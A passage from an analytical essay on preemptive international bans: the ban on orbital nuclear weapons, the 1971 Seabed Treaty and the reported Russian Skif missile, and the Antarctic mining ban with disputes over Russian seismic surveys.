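The institutes also want to make the weapon less useful, for example by hardening satellites against radiation and replacing lost ones quickly. In the model by Petersen and colleagues, tripling the radiation dose that satellites can take cuts losses a year after a ten-kiloton explosion from 92% to 19%, but makes little difference after a one-megaton explosion. Replacement satellites could also be exposed to the radiation for years.

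### What would count as failure

Many things that people call space weapons would not breach Article IV, because it covers only weapons of mass destruction. PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) and Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* (2026) both concern other weapons, already in orbit. Building Sputnik-S, arming it and keeping it near Moscow would also be lawful by McNamara's third reason, and launching it without the warhead would be lawful by his first.

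Launching the satellite with the warhead aboard would breach the ban, even if Russia never detonated the warhead. McNamara's second reason couldn't excuse the launch, because the satellite would stay in orbit. To launch lawfully, Russia would first have to give notice of withdrawal and wait a year, so a lawful launch in December 2026 is already impossible. If Russia did withdraw and then put a warhead in orbit, it would not have broken the ban, but the ban would have failed to restrain the state it most needed to restrain.

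A single breach would not necessarily end the ban for everyone else. It would be more serious if other governments excused a permanent weapon, as they excused the fractional missile in 1967, or put up their own. They are more likely to excuse one if the evidence is disputed. If Western intelligence services said a satellite was armed and Russia denied it, governments that wanted to avoid the quarrel could decide that the accusation was unproven.

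On the public record the ban has held, but for most of the period countries had little reason to break it. If the German reports are right, Russia wanted this weapon enough to build it but has left it on the ground for several years. The treaty may be the reason, since a launch would contradict Russia's statements and anger China and other countries with satellites at risk. Technical problems could also explain the delay, and Podvig recalls earlier reports that the satellite was behind schedule. Or Russia may get most of what it wants from the threat alone.

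## Nuclear weapons on the seabed

The main attraction of seabed weapons in the 1960s was that, unlike warheads in orbit, they might be hidden. An enemy knows where a missile silo on land is and can aim at it, but would first have to search the sea for a missile lying under several hundred metres of water. A state could also leave a nuclear mine on the seabed near a rival's port and set it off later by timer or signal.

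Missile submarines already hid in the sea, and their mobility made them harder to track than missiles fixed to the seabed would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a navy has a 2% chance each month of finding any particular hidden missile. Fixed missiles remain where they were found, so after three years the navy would know the locations of about 52% of them. If submarines slip away within a month of being found, the navy would know the locations of only about 2% of their missiles at any time, however long it searched. A submarine also has a crew to maintain its missiles and receive orders. A missile on the seabed would have to receive orders through a cable, which an enemy could trace or cut, or by a signal that carries through water.

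American officers studied the idea of putting nuclear weapons on the seabed. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* shows that General Wheeler named four systems to the committee in May 1968. The "ULM" was a submarine carrying intercontinental missiles. The "Turtle" would crawl or sit on the bottom, the "Sinbad" was a submersible whose middle section would stay in place, and "Rocksite" was a set of tunnels for missiles in capsules. None was in the Pentagon's five-year development programme. The United States later built the ULM under the name Trident.

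The other three would have been very expensive. Edward Wenk, a White House adviser on marine policy, noted that one small research submarine had cost $60 million. Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, thought the deep ocean was unattractive for strategic weapons at that time, and he worried about theft and accidental triggering. But he said that officials knew too little to study the possibility in detail, and the technology was improving. Barry (1972), in *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971*, thought new materials could lead to submarine hulls that worked at 20,000 feet.

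### Malta's proposal and the Soviet draft

The negotiations began in August 1967, when Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed reserving the ocean floor for peaceful purposes and using its resources for the benefit of all mankind. The General Assembly set up a committee that December, and the disarmament conference in Geneva took up the military questions.

On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty there that would have banned all military uses of the seabed more than 12 miles from shore. It would also have opened every seabed installation to inspection by states that allowed the same in return. According to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the draft would have outlawed the fixed systems that the United States used to track submarines and considered essential to its defence. The main one, SOSUS, was a network of underwater microphones cabled to shore. Soviet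 officials knew about SOSUS, as a US intelligence official had told Rusk in 1968, so they probably understood what they were asking Washington to give up.

The United States refused. Its own draft, presented on 22 May, banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and only more than three miles from the coast. Within about two months, it had rejected a ban that covered something it used and proposed one limited to weapons it had no plans to build. This is unusually direct evidence that the scope of the ban depended on what states would have to give up by accepting it.

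### What the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep

The Joint Chiefs opposed even the narrow ban. In a memo of 22 April 1969, attached to Ware's *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security* (1969), they wrote that a treaty would "bear a potential for grave harm". They accepted that it was too early to decide whether the United States should put weapons on the seabed, but thought it might need to one day. They also doubted that the United States could detect Soviet cheating.

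The Chiefs also objected to a ban because the Soviet Union had more land on which to spread its missiles, while the United States had better access to the deep oceans and better marine technology. They concluded that a ban was "clearly advantageous to the USSR". Nitze, by then deputy secretary of defense, had said in 1968 that the sea was a better place for American nuclear weapons than for Soviet ones.

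Young's idea that governments agree because they can't tell who would gain fits this case poorly. The Chiefs thought they could tell, and the United States accepted the ban anyway. It could do so because its submarines already exploited the geographical advantage and the treaty did not restrict them. Rusk also doubted that more nuclear weapons of any kind would make Americans safer. He said that Soviet missiles on the seabed would be aimed at American cities, and that putting American missiles there would not change that.

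Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, in a memorandum that the Joint Chiefs' own staff expected the Chiefs to lose the argument over whether to have a treaty. The staff therefore advised the Chiefs to contest four points of wording with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

| Disputed point | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Joint Chiefs, and the US draft of May 1969 | Treaty of 1971 |
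|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | All nuclear weapons on the seabed | Fixed weapons and fixed launchers | Weapons placed on the seabed, and their launchers and stores |
| Exempt band along the coast | 12 miles | 3 miles | 12 miles |
| Near another state's coast | Banned right up to the coast | Banned only up to that state's band | Banned, except under its territorial waters |
| Inspection | A formal right | No right to inspect | Observation, then consultation |

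The Chiefs lost on the treaty itself, but the American draft followed them on all four points. Keeny and Halperin thought none of the four was of overriding importance and expected the United States to compromise on them later. They predicted that the United States would give up the exception for weapons that crawl along the bottom if the Soviet Union dropped its ban on other military activities, and the final text roughly matches that exchange.

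The Chiefs' position on the coastal band suggests how little they valued seabed weapons. A 12-mile band would have left the United States about four times as much seabed for its own missiles as a 3-mile band. The Chiefs still asked for three miles because they feared that accepting 12 in one treaty would help other countries claim 12 miles of territorial sea, which could close more than 100 straits to American ships and aircraft. They expected the Soviet Union to resist the 3-mile figure, so they may not have thought it would take effect, but they were still more willing to risk losing the option of seabed weapons than passage through the straits.

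### Submarines, sensors and lost bombs

The 1971 treaty bans placing nuclear weapons on the seabed but not in the water above it, so submarines carrying nuclear missiles can still travel freely. The Nixon administration told the Senate that a vessel that could navigate through the water would count as a ship even while resting on the bottom, whereas a nuclear-armed vehicle that could move only along the bottom would be illegal. The ban also doesn't cover accidents. In 1968 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States would breach the proposed ban if it lost another nuclear weapon at sea, and Foster said it would not.

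Because the treaty covers only weapons of mass destruction and the equipment for them, SOSUS was safe, and so were conventional mines.

The seabed ban is stricter than the orbital one in that it covers launchers as well as weapons, so a state can't install empty launchers far out at sea and add the warheads later. American officials considered whether to ban launchers in March 1969. Their study, enclosed with Smith's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, mentions the political trouble over fractional orbital bombardment as a reason to include them.

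### How coastal states changed the rules on checking

This time the Soviet Union offered inspection and the Pentagon refused it. Ware called this a reversal of the long-held American view that any arms control agreement should provide for inspection. The Chiefs said that a right to inspect would not help with the hard part, which was finding a weapon on the seabed. The United States also had more seabed installations than any other country, so inspectors would mostly have examined American equipment.

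The two governments presented a joint draft on 7 October 1969, which left each state to check on others by observation. Many countries had no means of doing so. Others worried that foreign ships would use checking as an excuse to interfere with their continental shelves, where they hoped to find oil. The superpowers revised the draft three times in response to suggestions from other governments. The changes they accepted on checking gave coastal states three protections:

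1. A state checking on others must respect coastal states' rights to explore and exploit their continental shelves.
2. If nobody can tell who owns a suspicious object, the state that wants to examine it must invite nearby parties, including the coastal state, to take part.
3. A state without the necessary ships can ask another party for help, or use UN procedures.

Brazil also wanted a system for settling disputes about verification, but the treaty doesn't contain one. Any party can take a serious suspicion of a violation to the Security Council, where a nuclear power with a veto could block action against itself.

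The General Assembly approved the text on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American states all claimed rights up to 200 miles from shore, so the 12-mile line probably concerned them more than nuclear weapons did.

Weak verification was acceptable if small violations didn't matter. American negotiators argued that nobody would break the treaty to install only one or two weapons, and that a larger force would need big structures and a lot of visible activity. In 1968 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, agreed that his agency would find a large deployment but might miss a small one. But according to an intelligence estimate that August, the chances of detection were considerably lower in enclosed seas than in the open ocean, and American intelligence had almost no chance of finding unattended nuclear mines.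 The estimate also predicted that a state that wanted to escape the ban would probably prepare in secret and then renounce it openly.

### A treaty against something nobody planned

Critics, including Firmage and Henry in 1975, complained that the treaty prohibited something nobody intended to do. Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation in Geneva, became well known for criticizing how the superpowers put off real disarmament while they negotiated lesser measures.

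American records partly support her suspicion. Smith (1969), in a second *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, told Kissinger that the seabed was the only subject at Geneva that "appears to be negotiable". According to the March study, one advantage of a seabed treaty was that it would give the conference something to discuss and could reduce pressure for agreement on harder questions, such as a ban on all nuclear tests. India, Brazil and Sweden wanted progress on those questions. So the United States may have gained from the treaty even if seabed weapons were never a real prospect. Smith had also chosen the subject because agreement looked possible. Downs and colleagues say this kind of selection makes compliance records look better than they should.

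The treaty's defenders replied that this was the right time to act. Foster said in 1968 that it was usually much easier to agree not to arm an area than to disarm it. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) contains a similar argument for American diplomats to use with allies, that agreement might become impossible once deployments had begun. Hornig was more even-handed, asking whether it was riskier to give up a future military option or to let the arms race spread.

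American officials also worried that poorer nuclear states, which could not match a fleet of missile submarines, might use crude nuclear mines for blackmail. Wenk suggested that China might do so. Nitze was unconvinced, saying that countries seldom lay mines in peacetime and that the treaty would be ineffective in wartime. The fear about China did not come true. According to the March study, China was unlikely to sign any such agreement, but it joined the treaty in 1991.

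The defenders' argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger with evidence that a race would otherwise have happened. The treaty's limits allow a rough test. A party may put nuclear missiles on the seabed within 12 miles of its own coast. France, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have never joined, so the treaty doesn't stop them from putting missiles further out. If states wanted these weapons and only the treaty was holding them back, some would probably have appeared where the treaty doesn't ban them. Nobody has publicly identified any in more than fifty years.

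France is the most informative of these cases because it has had missile submarines since 1971 and could presumably have built seabed weapons too. The comparison is limited because water near the coast is often shallow, a weapon there may attract an attack close to the owner's own cities, and a successful secret deployment would leave no public record. France may also have held back because others did. Even so, the evidence suggests that most nuclear states didn't want seabed weapons.

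### Three reviews and no dispute

The parties reviewed the treaty in 1977 and concluded that it had been effective in its first five years. They reached much the same conclusion in 1983 and 1989, and planned to meet again no earlier than 1996, but that meeting never took place. According to FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Conference on Disarmament decided in 1992 that further reviews were unnecessary.

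When the parties called the treaty "effective", they could have meant only that nobody seemed to have broken it. No party had accused another of placing a weapon, so the conferences never had to decide a case. The parties had promised in Article V to negotiate further measures against an arms race on the seabed, but no wider treaty followed. Treves wrote in *Military Installations, Structures, and Devices on the Seabed* (1980) that governments seemed to have lost interest in regulating military uses of the seabed once they had concluded the treaty.

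### Skif, the reported Russian missile

On 21 May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia was working on a secret project to station nuclear missiles on the seabed. *Russia's secret "Skythen" project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) summarises their findings. The missile, which NATO calls Skif, is said to be a modified version of Russia's submarine-launched Sineva. Russia would hide it several hundred metres underwater and activate it remotely. Western intelligence services have been watching the *Zvezdochka*, a 96-metre ship with heavy cranes, in connection with the project.

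The Russian commentator Sergei Marzhetsky had described a similar weapon six months earlier, www1.ru (2025) reported. In his account, a submarine releases a sealed container that lies on the seabed for months. When a signal arrives, the container turns upright and the missile fires. Marzhetsky presented Skif as an answer to Golden Dome, the missile defence that the United States is planning. That makes limited sense, because lying on the seabed helps a missile survive until launch but does not make it harder to shoot down in flight than the same missile launched from a submarine.

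Saving money is a better motive. Helge Adrians, a German naval officer at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, told the broadcasters that seabed missiles could let Russia keep its nuclear deterrent with fewer submarines and crews. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia may revive Cold War-era underwater missile program* (2026) notes that the war in Ukraine has strained Russia's budget. This has made submarines, the permitted substitute, harder to afford and may have raised the payoff from a seabed missile.

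The United States once considered and rejected a similar design, Orca, a missile in a capsule that would rise to the surface before launch. Euromaidan Press dates the Pentagon's study to 1980, while RBC-Ukraine puts the project in the 1960s. If the later date is right, the United States was still studying the idea nine years after it signed the treaty. Planners reportedly dropped it because they couldn't send data to the missiles or test them without revealing the missiles' location. Neither account mentions the treaty as a reason. Skif would face the same problems, and Online.ua's *Putin is trying to implement the secret project "Scythian" with nuclear weapons* lists ocean currents and silt as further ones.

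The evidence that Skif exists is suggestive. Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of Russia's Aerospace Forces, said in 2017 that Skif missiles, which hide on the seabed, were already in Russia's arsenal, and the broadcasters reported that the first tests took place several years ago. But most of the 2026 coverage repeats one investigation, which relied partly on unnamed intelligence sources. The *Zvezdochka* also has other uses, including work on Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo. According to *Poseidon Torpedo*, a profile of that weapon, Skif may instead be a version of Poseidon that waits on the seabed, though this rests on "reports and rumors". NATO and Russia's defence ministry declined to comment on the German report, and Russia's embassy in Berlin said it had no information.

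Nobody has shown that Russia has placed an armed missile on the seabed. Deutsche Welle's *NATO Suspects Russia May Be Placing Nuclear Missiles on the Ocean Floor* (2026) describes naval activity that "may indicate" attempts to place missiles *capable* of carrying nuclear warheads. If the missile is a modified Sineva, it is likely to have a nuclear warhead, because Russia built the Sineva to carry them.

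Whether Skif would breach the treaty depends mainly on where Russia puts it. The treaty would allow a nuclear-armed Skif, or an empty launcher designed for one, within 12 miles of Russia's own coast but not farther out. The broadcasters say the project would use Russian waters. Adrians likewise told Sulimanec (2026, *Rusi žele nuklearne rakete na dnu mora*) that Russia would lower the containers to the seabed in the Russian Arctic.

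Russia may be able to use much more of the sea than a 12-mile strip. NV's *Russia may place nuclear missiles on seafloor* names Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, as a likely staging area. The Soviet Union claimed the White Sea as internal waters, and if other states accept that claim, the 12 miles start at the sea's mouth and the whole sea is exempt. American diplomats saw this problem in May 1969 and wanted an understanding with Moscow about such seas. The White Sea is up to about 340 metres deep, which fits the German description, and American intelligence expected missiles to be hardest to find in enclosed seas like this one.

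Russia would lose little by keeping Skif in its home waters. The Sineva missile can fly more than 8,000 km, and Washington is about 7,300 km from Severodvinsk. Russia could also guard the missiles more easily there. If it does deploy them close to home, the treaty may have influenced the choice, but convenience would explain it just as well. The ban therefore remains largely untested. A clear test would require a state that wanted to put nuclear missiles on the seabed more than 12 miles from shore and had no submarine or stretch of its own coast that would serve as well.

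## Mining in Antarctica

Antarctica is the only one of the four cases in which governments first agreed on rules for the activity and then banned it. On 2 June 1988, after six years of talks, they adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in Wellington, which would have allowed mining under strict conditions. In October 1991 they signed the Madrid Protocol, which forbids mining. Nobody found a valuable deposit between those dates or showed that none existed. The expected value of Antarctic minerals had hardly changed, so it can't explain the change of policy.

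### Rules for minerals nobody had found

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 doesn't mention minerals or settle who owns the continent. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claim parts of it. The United States and most other countries don't recognise these claims, and the treaty freezes the dispute.

In 1969, companies began asking governments about looking for oil off Antarctica, and the jump in oil prices in 1973 increased their interest. Governments had no agreed procedure for granting permission, so they feared that doing so would undermine the Antarctic Treaty. In 1977 the Consultative Parties called for voluntary restraint while they worked on rules, and in 1981 they decided to negotiate a convention.

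*Polar Prospects* (1989), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examines the Antarctic minerals convention. Its chapter *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention* gives five reasons for the talks. The fifth is that governments thought they were much more likely to agree before anyone made a major discovery. After a discovery, a country with ore in the area it claimed might insist on owning it, and others might try to mine it anyway. Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom have overlapping claims on the Antarctic Peninsula, and Argentina and the United Kingdom had fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

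Most of the negotiators believed that a large mineral find without agreed rules could start a "gold rush" and break up the treaty system. They negotiated for six years largely to protect that system, so the length of the talks doesn't show that they expected much money from mining.

### What experts expected in 1989

Nobody knew of an Antarctic deposit worth mining. *Summary, Issues, and Options*, the opening chapter of the congressional study, predicted that no oil field or metal mine would open there for about three decades, "if ever". A deposit would have to be world-class in size and quality to cover its development costs, and the study estimated that only a handful of such deposits remained undiscovered worldwide.

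Ice covers about 98% of Antarctica, so the best prospects for oil were in basins under the surrounding sea. The Office of Technology Assessment studied a hypothetical oil field in the Ross Sea, where equipment would have to withstand icebergs and sea ice three to six feet thick. It thought engineers could probably adapt Arctic methods. Technology was perhaps the easiest obstacle to overcome, and cost was a bigger one.

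At a discount rate of 5%, a gain 30 years away is still worth about 23% as much as the same gain today. So if governments gave up little by accepting the mining ban, this was mainly because they thought a profitable find was unlikely.

Still, one of the four main American interests in Antarctica was to keep open the chance for US companies to develop its resources if that ever became feasible.

### How the Wellington convention would have worked

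The convention divided mineral activity into prospecting, exploration and development, with stricter controls on the later stages:

1. A company could start prospecting if a member state sponsored it. That state would check that the company was fit for the work and supervise it.
2. Before any exploration, the parties would have to conclude a separate agreement on liability for damage.
3. A commission would then decide whether to open a particular area for a particular mineral. All its members, 22 at the time, would have to agree.
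4. A committee of four claimant states and six others would set the terms for that area. To grant an exploration permit, it would need a two-thirds vote, including a majority of each group.
5. The successful company would have the exclusive right to explore for the mineral and, after a further review, to develop what it found.

The third step made the convention close to a ban. If, for illustration, each state independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to open an area, the chance that all 22 would agree would be about 32%. Lifting the Madrid ban requires the agreement of all the Consultative Parties. There were 26 in 1991, so on the same assumption the chance would be about 26%. A state that accepted the ban instead of the convention therefore gave up less than it seems, because it had little prospect of a permit under the convention.

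The convention was still more favourable to mining in that it allowed prospecting without everyone's consent and created the legal basis that investors needed. According to the congressional study, American companies would have had no interest in Antarctic minerals without an established legal regime. Rules meant to restrain mining could therefore have made it more likely, which gave opponents of mining a good reason to resist them.

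### Australia and France refuse

The convention could not enter into force without the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven claimant states. By August 1989 two of the claimants, Australia and France, had not signed, and both said they were concerned about the environment.

Two oil spills had strengthened that concern. In January 1989 the *Bahía Paraíso*, an Argentine supply ship, ran aground near an American research station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked about 600,000 litres of fuel. In March the *Exxon Valdez* spilled around 40 million litres off Alaska. In May, Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, announced that his country would not sign.

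Campaigners had already built support for this decision. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), a group of environmental organisations, had spent years calling for a "World Park Antarctica" (MercoPress, 2016). In France, the undersea explorer Jacques Cousteau led a popular campaign against the convention.

Australia also had a claim to protect, covering about 42% of the continent. Its treasurer, Paul Keating, objected that the convention would give away control over minerals there without guaranteeing Australia any royalties. A ban would leave the claim as it was and stop other countries from profiting from minerals in that territory.

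The spills helped the campaigners, but they don't fully explain why Australia and France rejected the convention, because British and American officials knew about the same accidents and still preferred it. Australia and France had territorial claims, unlike the United States. The United Kingdom was also a claimant and differed from them mainly in its domestic politics.

In *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, Phil Tracey of the Australian Antarctic Division calls the ban "a rapid change in thinking". In September 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment still recommended ratifying the convention and doubted that governments could have negotiated a fundamentally different compromise. Within two years, governments had agreed to ban mining instead.

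### The American objection of 1991

The United States gradually came to support a ban. In 1990 Congress prohibited Americans from prospecting or mining in Antarctica and called for an international agreement to do the same. By the end of April 1991 negotiators in Madrid had a draft protocol that banned mining and allowed a review after 50 years.

President George H. W. Bush's administration objected to the terms of that review. Under the draft, even after 50 years, any one of the 26 Consultative Parties could block a change by refusing to ratify it, and the others would have no way to withdraw from the ban. In June the United States declined to accept the text, although most other governments were ready to sign.

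The negotiators added the right to withdraw if an agreed change to the ban has not taken effect within three years, and Bush announced in July that the United States would sign.

This dispute is some of the best evidence for the second view. An administration that thought Antarctic minerals would never matter would have had little reason to delay a popular treaty over an exit that nobody could use until the 2050s. But the administration insisted only on the exit and accepted a ban of more than 60 years, which suggests that it placed little value on mining in its own time and mainly wanted to keep the choice open for later governments.

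### What the protocol forbids and how it can change

Article 7 of the protocol is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." It covers prospecting as well as digging and drilling, and parties can't make reservations to it. But the protocol doesn't define scientific research, so the same voyage may be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

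The ban has no expiry date, although many people believe it ends in 2048. Under Article 25, the procedure for amending the protocol changes in January 2048.

| | Until January 2048 | From January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a change | The Consultative Parties can agree on one at any time | Any Consultative Party can also demand a review conference |
| Adopting it | All 29 Consultative Parties | A majority of all parties, including at least 20 of the 26 original Consultative Parties |
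| Ratifying it | All 29 | Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all 26 original ones |
| Condition for lifting the mining ban | A binding system of rules for mining must be in force | The same |
| If ratification stalls | The ban continues and nobody gains a right to leave | After three years, any party can give two years' notice of withdrawal |

If governments do nothing, the ban on Antarctic mining will continue after 2048. It could also be lifted before then, even next year, if all the Consultative Parties agreed and a binding set of mining rules were in force. The official notes to the UK's *Antarctic Act 2013* describe both requirements.

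Changing the ban will be only slightly easier after 2048. Three-quarters of the 29 Consultative Parties is 22 states, but all 26 original Consultative Parties must ratify, so the real minimum is 26. Only the three newer parties, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine, will lose their power to block a change. *Introducing the Protocol*, by the campaign group ASOC, describes these conditions as "an extremely high bar" and a change in 2048 as very unlikely.

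The right to withdraw is the more important difference. Suppose a review conference in 2048 adopts new mining rules over Australia's objection, and Australia refuses to ratify them. The ban stays in force, but the states that wanted to mine can start leaving in about 2053. A single state's refusal can therefore preserve the ban without keeping those states bound by it.

Withdrawing from the protocol wouldn't make mining simple. A state that left would presumably remain in the Antarctic Treaty, which freezes territorial claims and contains no rules on minerals, so a company would still have no secure title to what it found. Governments were already worried about this problem in the 1970s.

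### Resources are not reserves

A mineral *resource* is material that geologists know or think is in the ground. A *reserve* is the part of a resource that someone has measured and could extract at a profit with current prices and methods. A region can therefore have enormous estimated resources and no reserves.

The best-known estimate of Antarctic oil and gas comes from Rosgeo, Russia's state geological company. After a survey off Queen Maud Land, Rosgeo (2020) put the "potential" hydrocarbon resources of the sedimentary basins it had identified at about 70 billion tonnes. Its ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, had towed a seven-kilometre cable to record echoes from rock layers under the seabed. These echoes can indicate where oil might have collected, but only a well can confirm that it is there, and nobody has drilled an oil exploration well in Antarctica.

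News reports convert the estimate of 70 billion tonnes to around 500 billion barrels of oil, which is nearly twice Saudi Arabia's reserves. But the estimate includes gas and is a guess about undrilled rock, while Saudi Arabia has already found its oil and can sell it.

The estimate must be rough because the survey lines are far apart. Rosgeo reports more than 140,000 km of lines from all its Antarctic work at sea, most of it in an area of more than 4.5 million square kilometres. If all the lines were in that area, parallel and evenly spaced, they would be about 32 km apart. A company choosing where to drill would normally want lines less than a kilometre apart. Rosgeo's data can identify large basins but can't show that any of them contains a field worth developing.

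Reports have also confused the location of the surveys. The Maritime Executive's *UK's Parliament Probes Russian Oil Exploration in Antarctica* places them in territory that the United Kingdom claims. Russian ships have worked there too, but Rosgeo says its marine surveys were mainly in the Indian Ocean sector. The 2020 survey took place in Queen Maud Land, which Norway claims.

The estimate has grown by 40%. A 2010 Rosgeo report gave about 50 billion tonnes, according to *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026), an investigation by the South African news outlet Daily Maverick. More surveying often raises estimates of potential resources, but it doesn't reduce the cost of extraction, so the increase doesn't imply a large rise in the value of Antarctic oil. In the price formula, the new figure may raise V slightly, but we can infer little from it about V − S.

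### Science or prospecting?

Russia began its Antarctic surveys in the late 1970s, before the ban, and has continued them since it took effect. Russia says the surveys are scientific research, which Article 7 allows. The Office of Technology Assessment warned of this problem in 1989, saying that someone might make a discovery through "prospecting thinly veiled as research".

Geologists use the same airguns and cables to study how continents broke apart and to look for oil, so the methods don't show which purpose a survey had. The data can also serve both purposes. Walters (2025), in *Westminster moves to counter Russian 'mining' in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe*, notes that a recent study led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute used the ship's 1994 measurements to help explain the origin of an undersea plateau.

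The surveyors' own statements make the purpose of the work easier to judge. In 2017 the Rosgeo subsidiary that operates the *Karpinsky* described its work as "of a geopolitical nature" and said the work guaranteed Russia a full part in any future development of Antarctic minerals. Its 2022 report cites a government decree that lists assessing the continent's mineral potential as one of the aims of the research. The subsidiary's description comes close to the 1988 convention's definition of prospecting as work to identify areas of mineral potential for possible exploration and development.

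Daily Maverick found minutes of a 2019 meeting at the subsidiary and compared them with a report Russia submitted to the Antarctic Treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026. The minutes describe a survey between the Amundsen and Ross Seas and give its objective as assessing the "mineral resource potential" of Antarctica and its seas. The report covers a later survey in the same area, in 2024–25. It lists nearly the same techniques as the minutes but presents the work as scientific research.

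Openness is another test of whether the surveys are science or prospecting. The Antarctic Treaty requires parties to exchange scientific results and make them freely available, whereas a prospector would want to keep valuable findings private. The subsidiary stopped publishing regular expedition reports after protests against the ship in Cape Town in 2022–23. Stopping the reports counts against the claim that the surveys are ordinary science, although the protests also gave the subsidiary a reason to avoid publicity.

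The ship's tracking signal placed it in Russian and Baltic waters during the season when, according to Russia's report, it was surveying off Antarctica. As late as December 2025, the Estonian Navy said that the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024, which contradicts the Russian report. Daily Maverick thinks the ship broadcast false positions to hide illegal prospecting, and an Estonian official had confirmed one case of false signals in September 2024.

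False signals wouldn't prove that the purpose was prospecting. The United States had sanctioned the ship in February 2024, which gave its operator another reason to hide its position. Russia also disclosed the survey in an official document, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought the work was plainly illegal. Russia most likely considers the surveys lawful, or at least defensible, and wants the information in case the rules change. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* describes Russian state documents and scientific papers about exploiting the region if the parties revise the ban around 2048.

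### How other governments have responded

The British Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee questioned ministers about the surveys on 8 May 2024, in a hearing recorded in *The UK and the Antarctic Environment* (2024). Klaus Dodds, a specialist in polar politics, had warned the committee in written evidence that Russia might be collecting seismic data for prospecting. The MP Anna McMorrin asked the minister David Rutley whether he was content to believe Russia's account (Daily Maverick, 2024). Rutley said the United Kingdom would keep monitoring the ship.

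Jane Rumble, the Foreign Office's head of polar affairs, told the committee that there was no evidence of a breach. She said Russia had assured treaty meetings several times that the work was scientific. Walters found only one such assurance in the meeting records, from 2002. Rumble also argued that extracting minerals would need different equipment from surveying. That is true, but prospecting, which is also banned, can be done with surveying equipment.

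The committee's June 2025 report was firmer. It found that the nature and intent of the surveys "cast doubt on compliance" with the ban, and the committee wanted Russia to disclose all its data. The UK government accepted most of the committee's recommendations. The *UK Antarctic Strategy to 2035* (2025) includes the government's promise to challenge anyone who tries to undermine the ban, which it calls "indefinite".

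A government could go further and use the protocol's binding dispute procedure, which would let a court or tribunal decide where science ends and prospecting begins. No government has publicly brought such a case against Russia. Other governments may think they would lose, or may want to avoid a quarrel that could damage cooperation in Antarctica. They may also consider the surveys too minor to challenge while nobody is drilling.

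Governments have preferred to reaffirm the ban, as the parties did in 2016 and again, with Russia, in Helsinki in 2023. The British minister Stephen Doughty told Parliament that all parties, including Russia, reaffirm the prohibition (Parallel Parliament, *Antarctica*, 2025). These statements are weak evidence of what states will do later. A government that hoped to mine in the 2050s could sincerely support the ban today, because it would not want its rivals to start first.

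The parties met in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs covers climate change, tourism, emperor penguins and the exchange of information, but doesn't mention mining. According to Daily Maverick, no state submitted a paper about the Russian surveys. ASOC, whose campaigners once led the opposition to mining, didn't raise it either in its *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026). Since the campaigners criticised the governments freely on other subjects, their silence on mining suggests that they saw no immediate threat to the ban.

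### Has mining become more attractive?

The congressional study estimated that no mine could open for 30 years, a period that ended in 2019. No country has opened a mine or shown that it has found a profitable deposit. Oil prices have at times been far higher than in 1991, reaching about $147 a barrel in 2008, but no government formally proposed lifting the ban. Higher prices also encouraged production elsewhere, for example from American shale, which gave buyers a cheaper alternative to Antarctic oil.

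Melting ice could reduce some costs, because ground that is now buried may become accessible and ships may be able to work for more of the year where sea ice retreats. But the ice would have to retreat over a valuable deposit to make much difference on land, and most of the continent would stay covered for a very long time. A mine would still be far from ports, workers and customers. Offshore, more icebergs could make drilling more dangerous.

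Political interest in the region has risen more clearly than the value of its minerals. Russia plans to expand its Russkaya station on the unclaimed coast, and China has announced a summer base in the same sector. In March 2026 the Russian embassy in South Africa described research in the little-explored Pacific sector as one of the main tasks of Russia's Antarctic programme until 2028. These stations could help with future mining, but states also build them for research and influence. Russian and Chinese opposition to marine reserves isn't evidence about mining, since those disputes also concern fishing.

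The ban may have influenced how Russia describes its surveys, but there is little sign that it stopped them. It is also hard to show that the ban prevented any mining, because companies would still have faced high costs and an unresolved dispute over ownership without it. The Wellington convention would have removed part of the ownership obstacle, so the ban's main effect may have been to keep investors away by leaving them without rules for investing.

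An exploratory oil well would challenge the ban more clearly than another seismic survey, because drilling into a likely oil trap would be much harder to defend as science and would be the first step towards turning a potential resource into a reserve. A formal proposal for new mining rules would also show that a government now wanted the minerals enough to say so openly.

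## Human reproductive cloning

A private clinic might be able to clone a person if it had enough eggs and a skilled technician, whereas only a government, or a company backed by one, could arm a satellite or open a mine in Antarctica. International rules on cloning therefore depend on national laws to bind the people who might try it.

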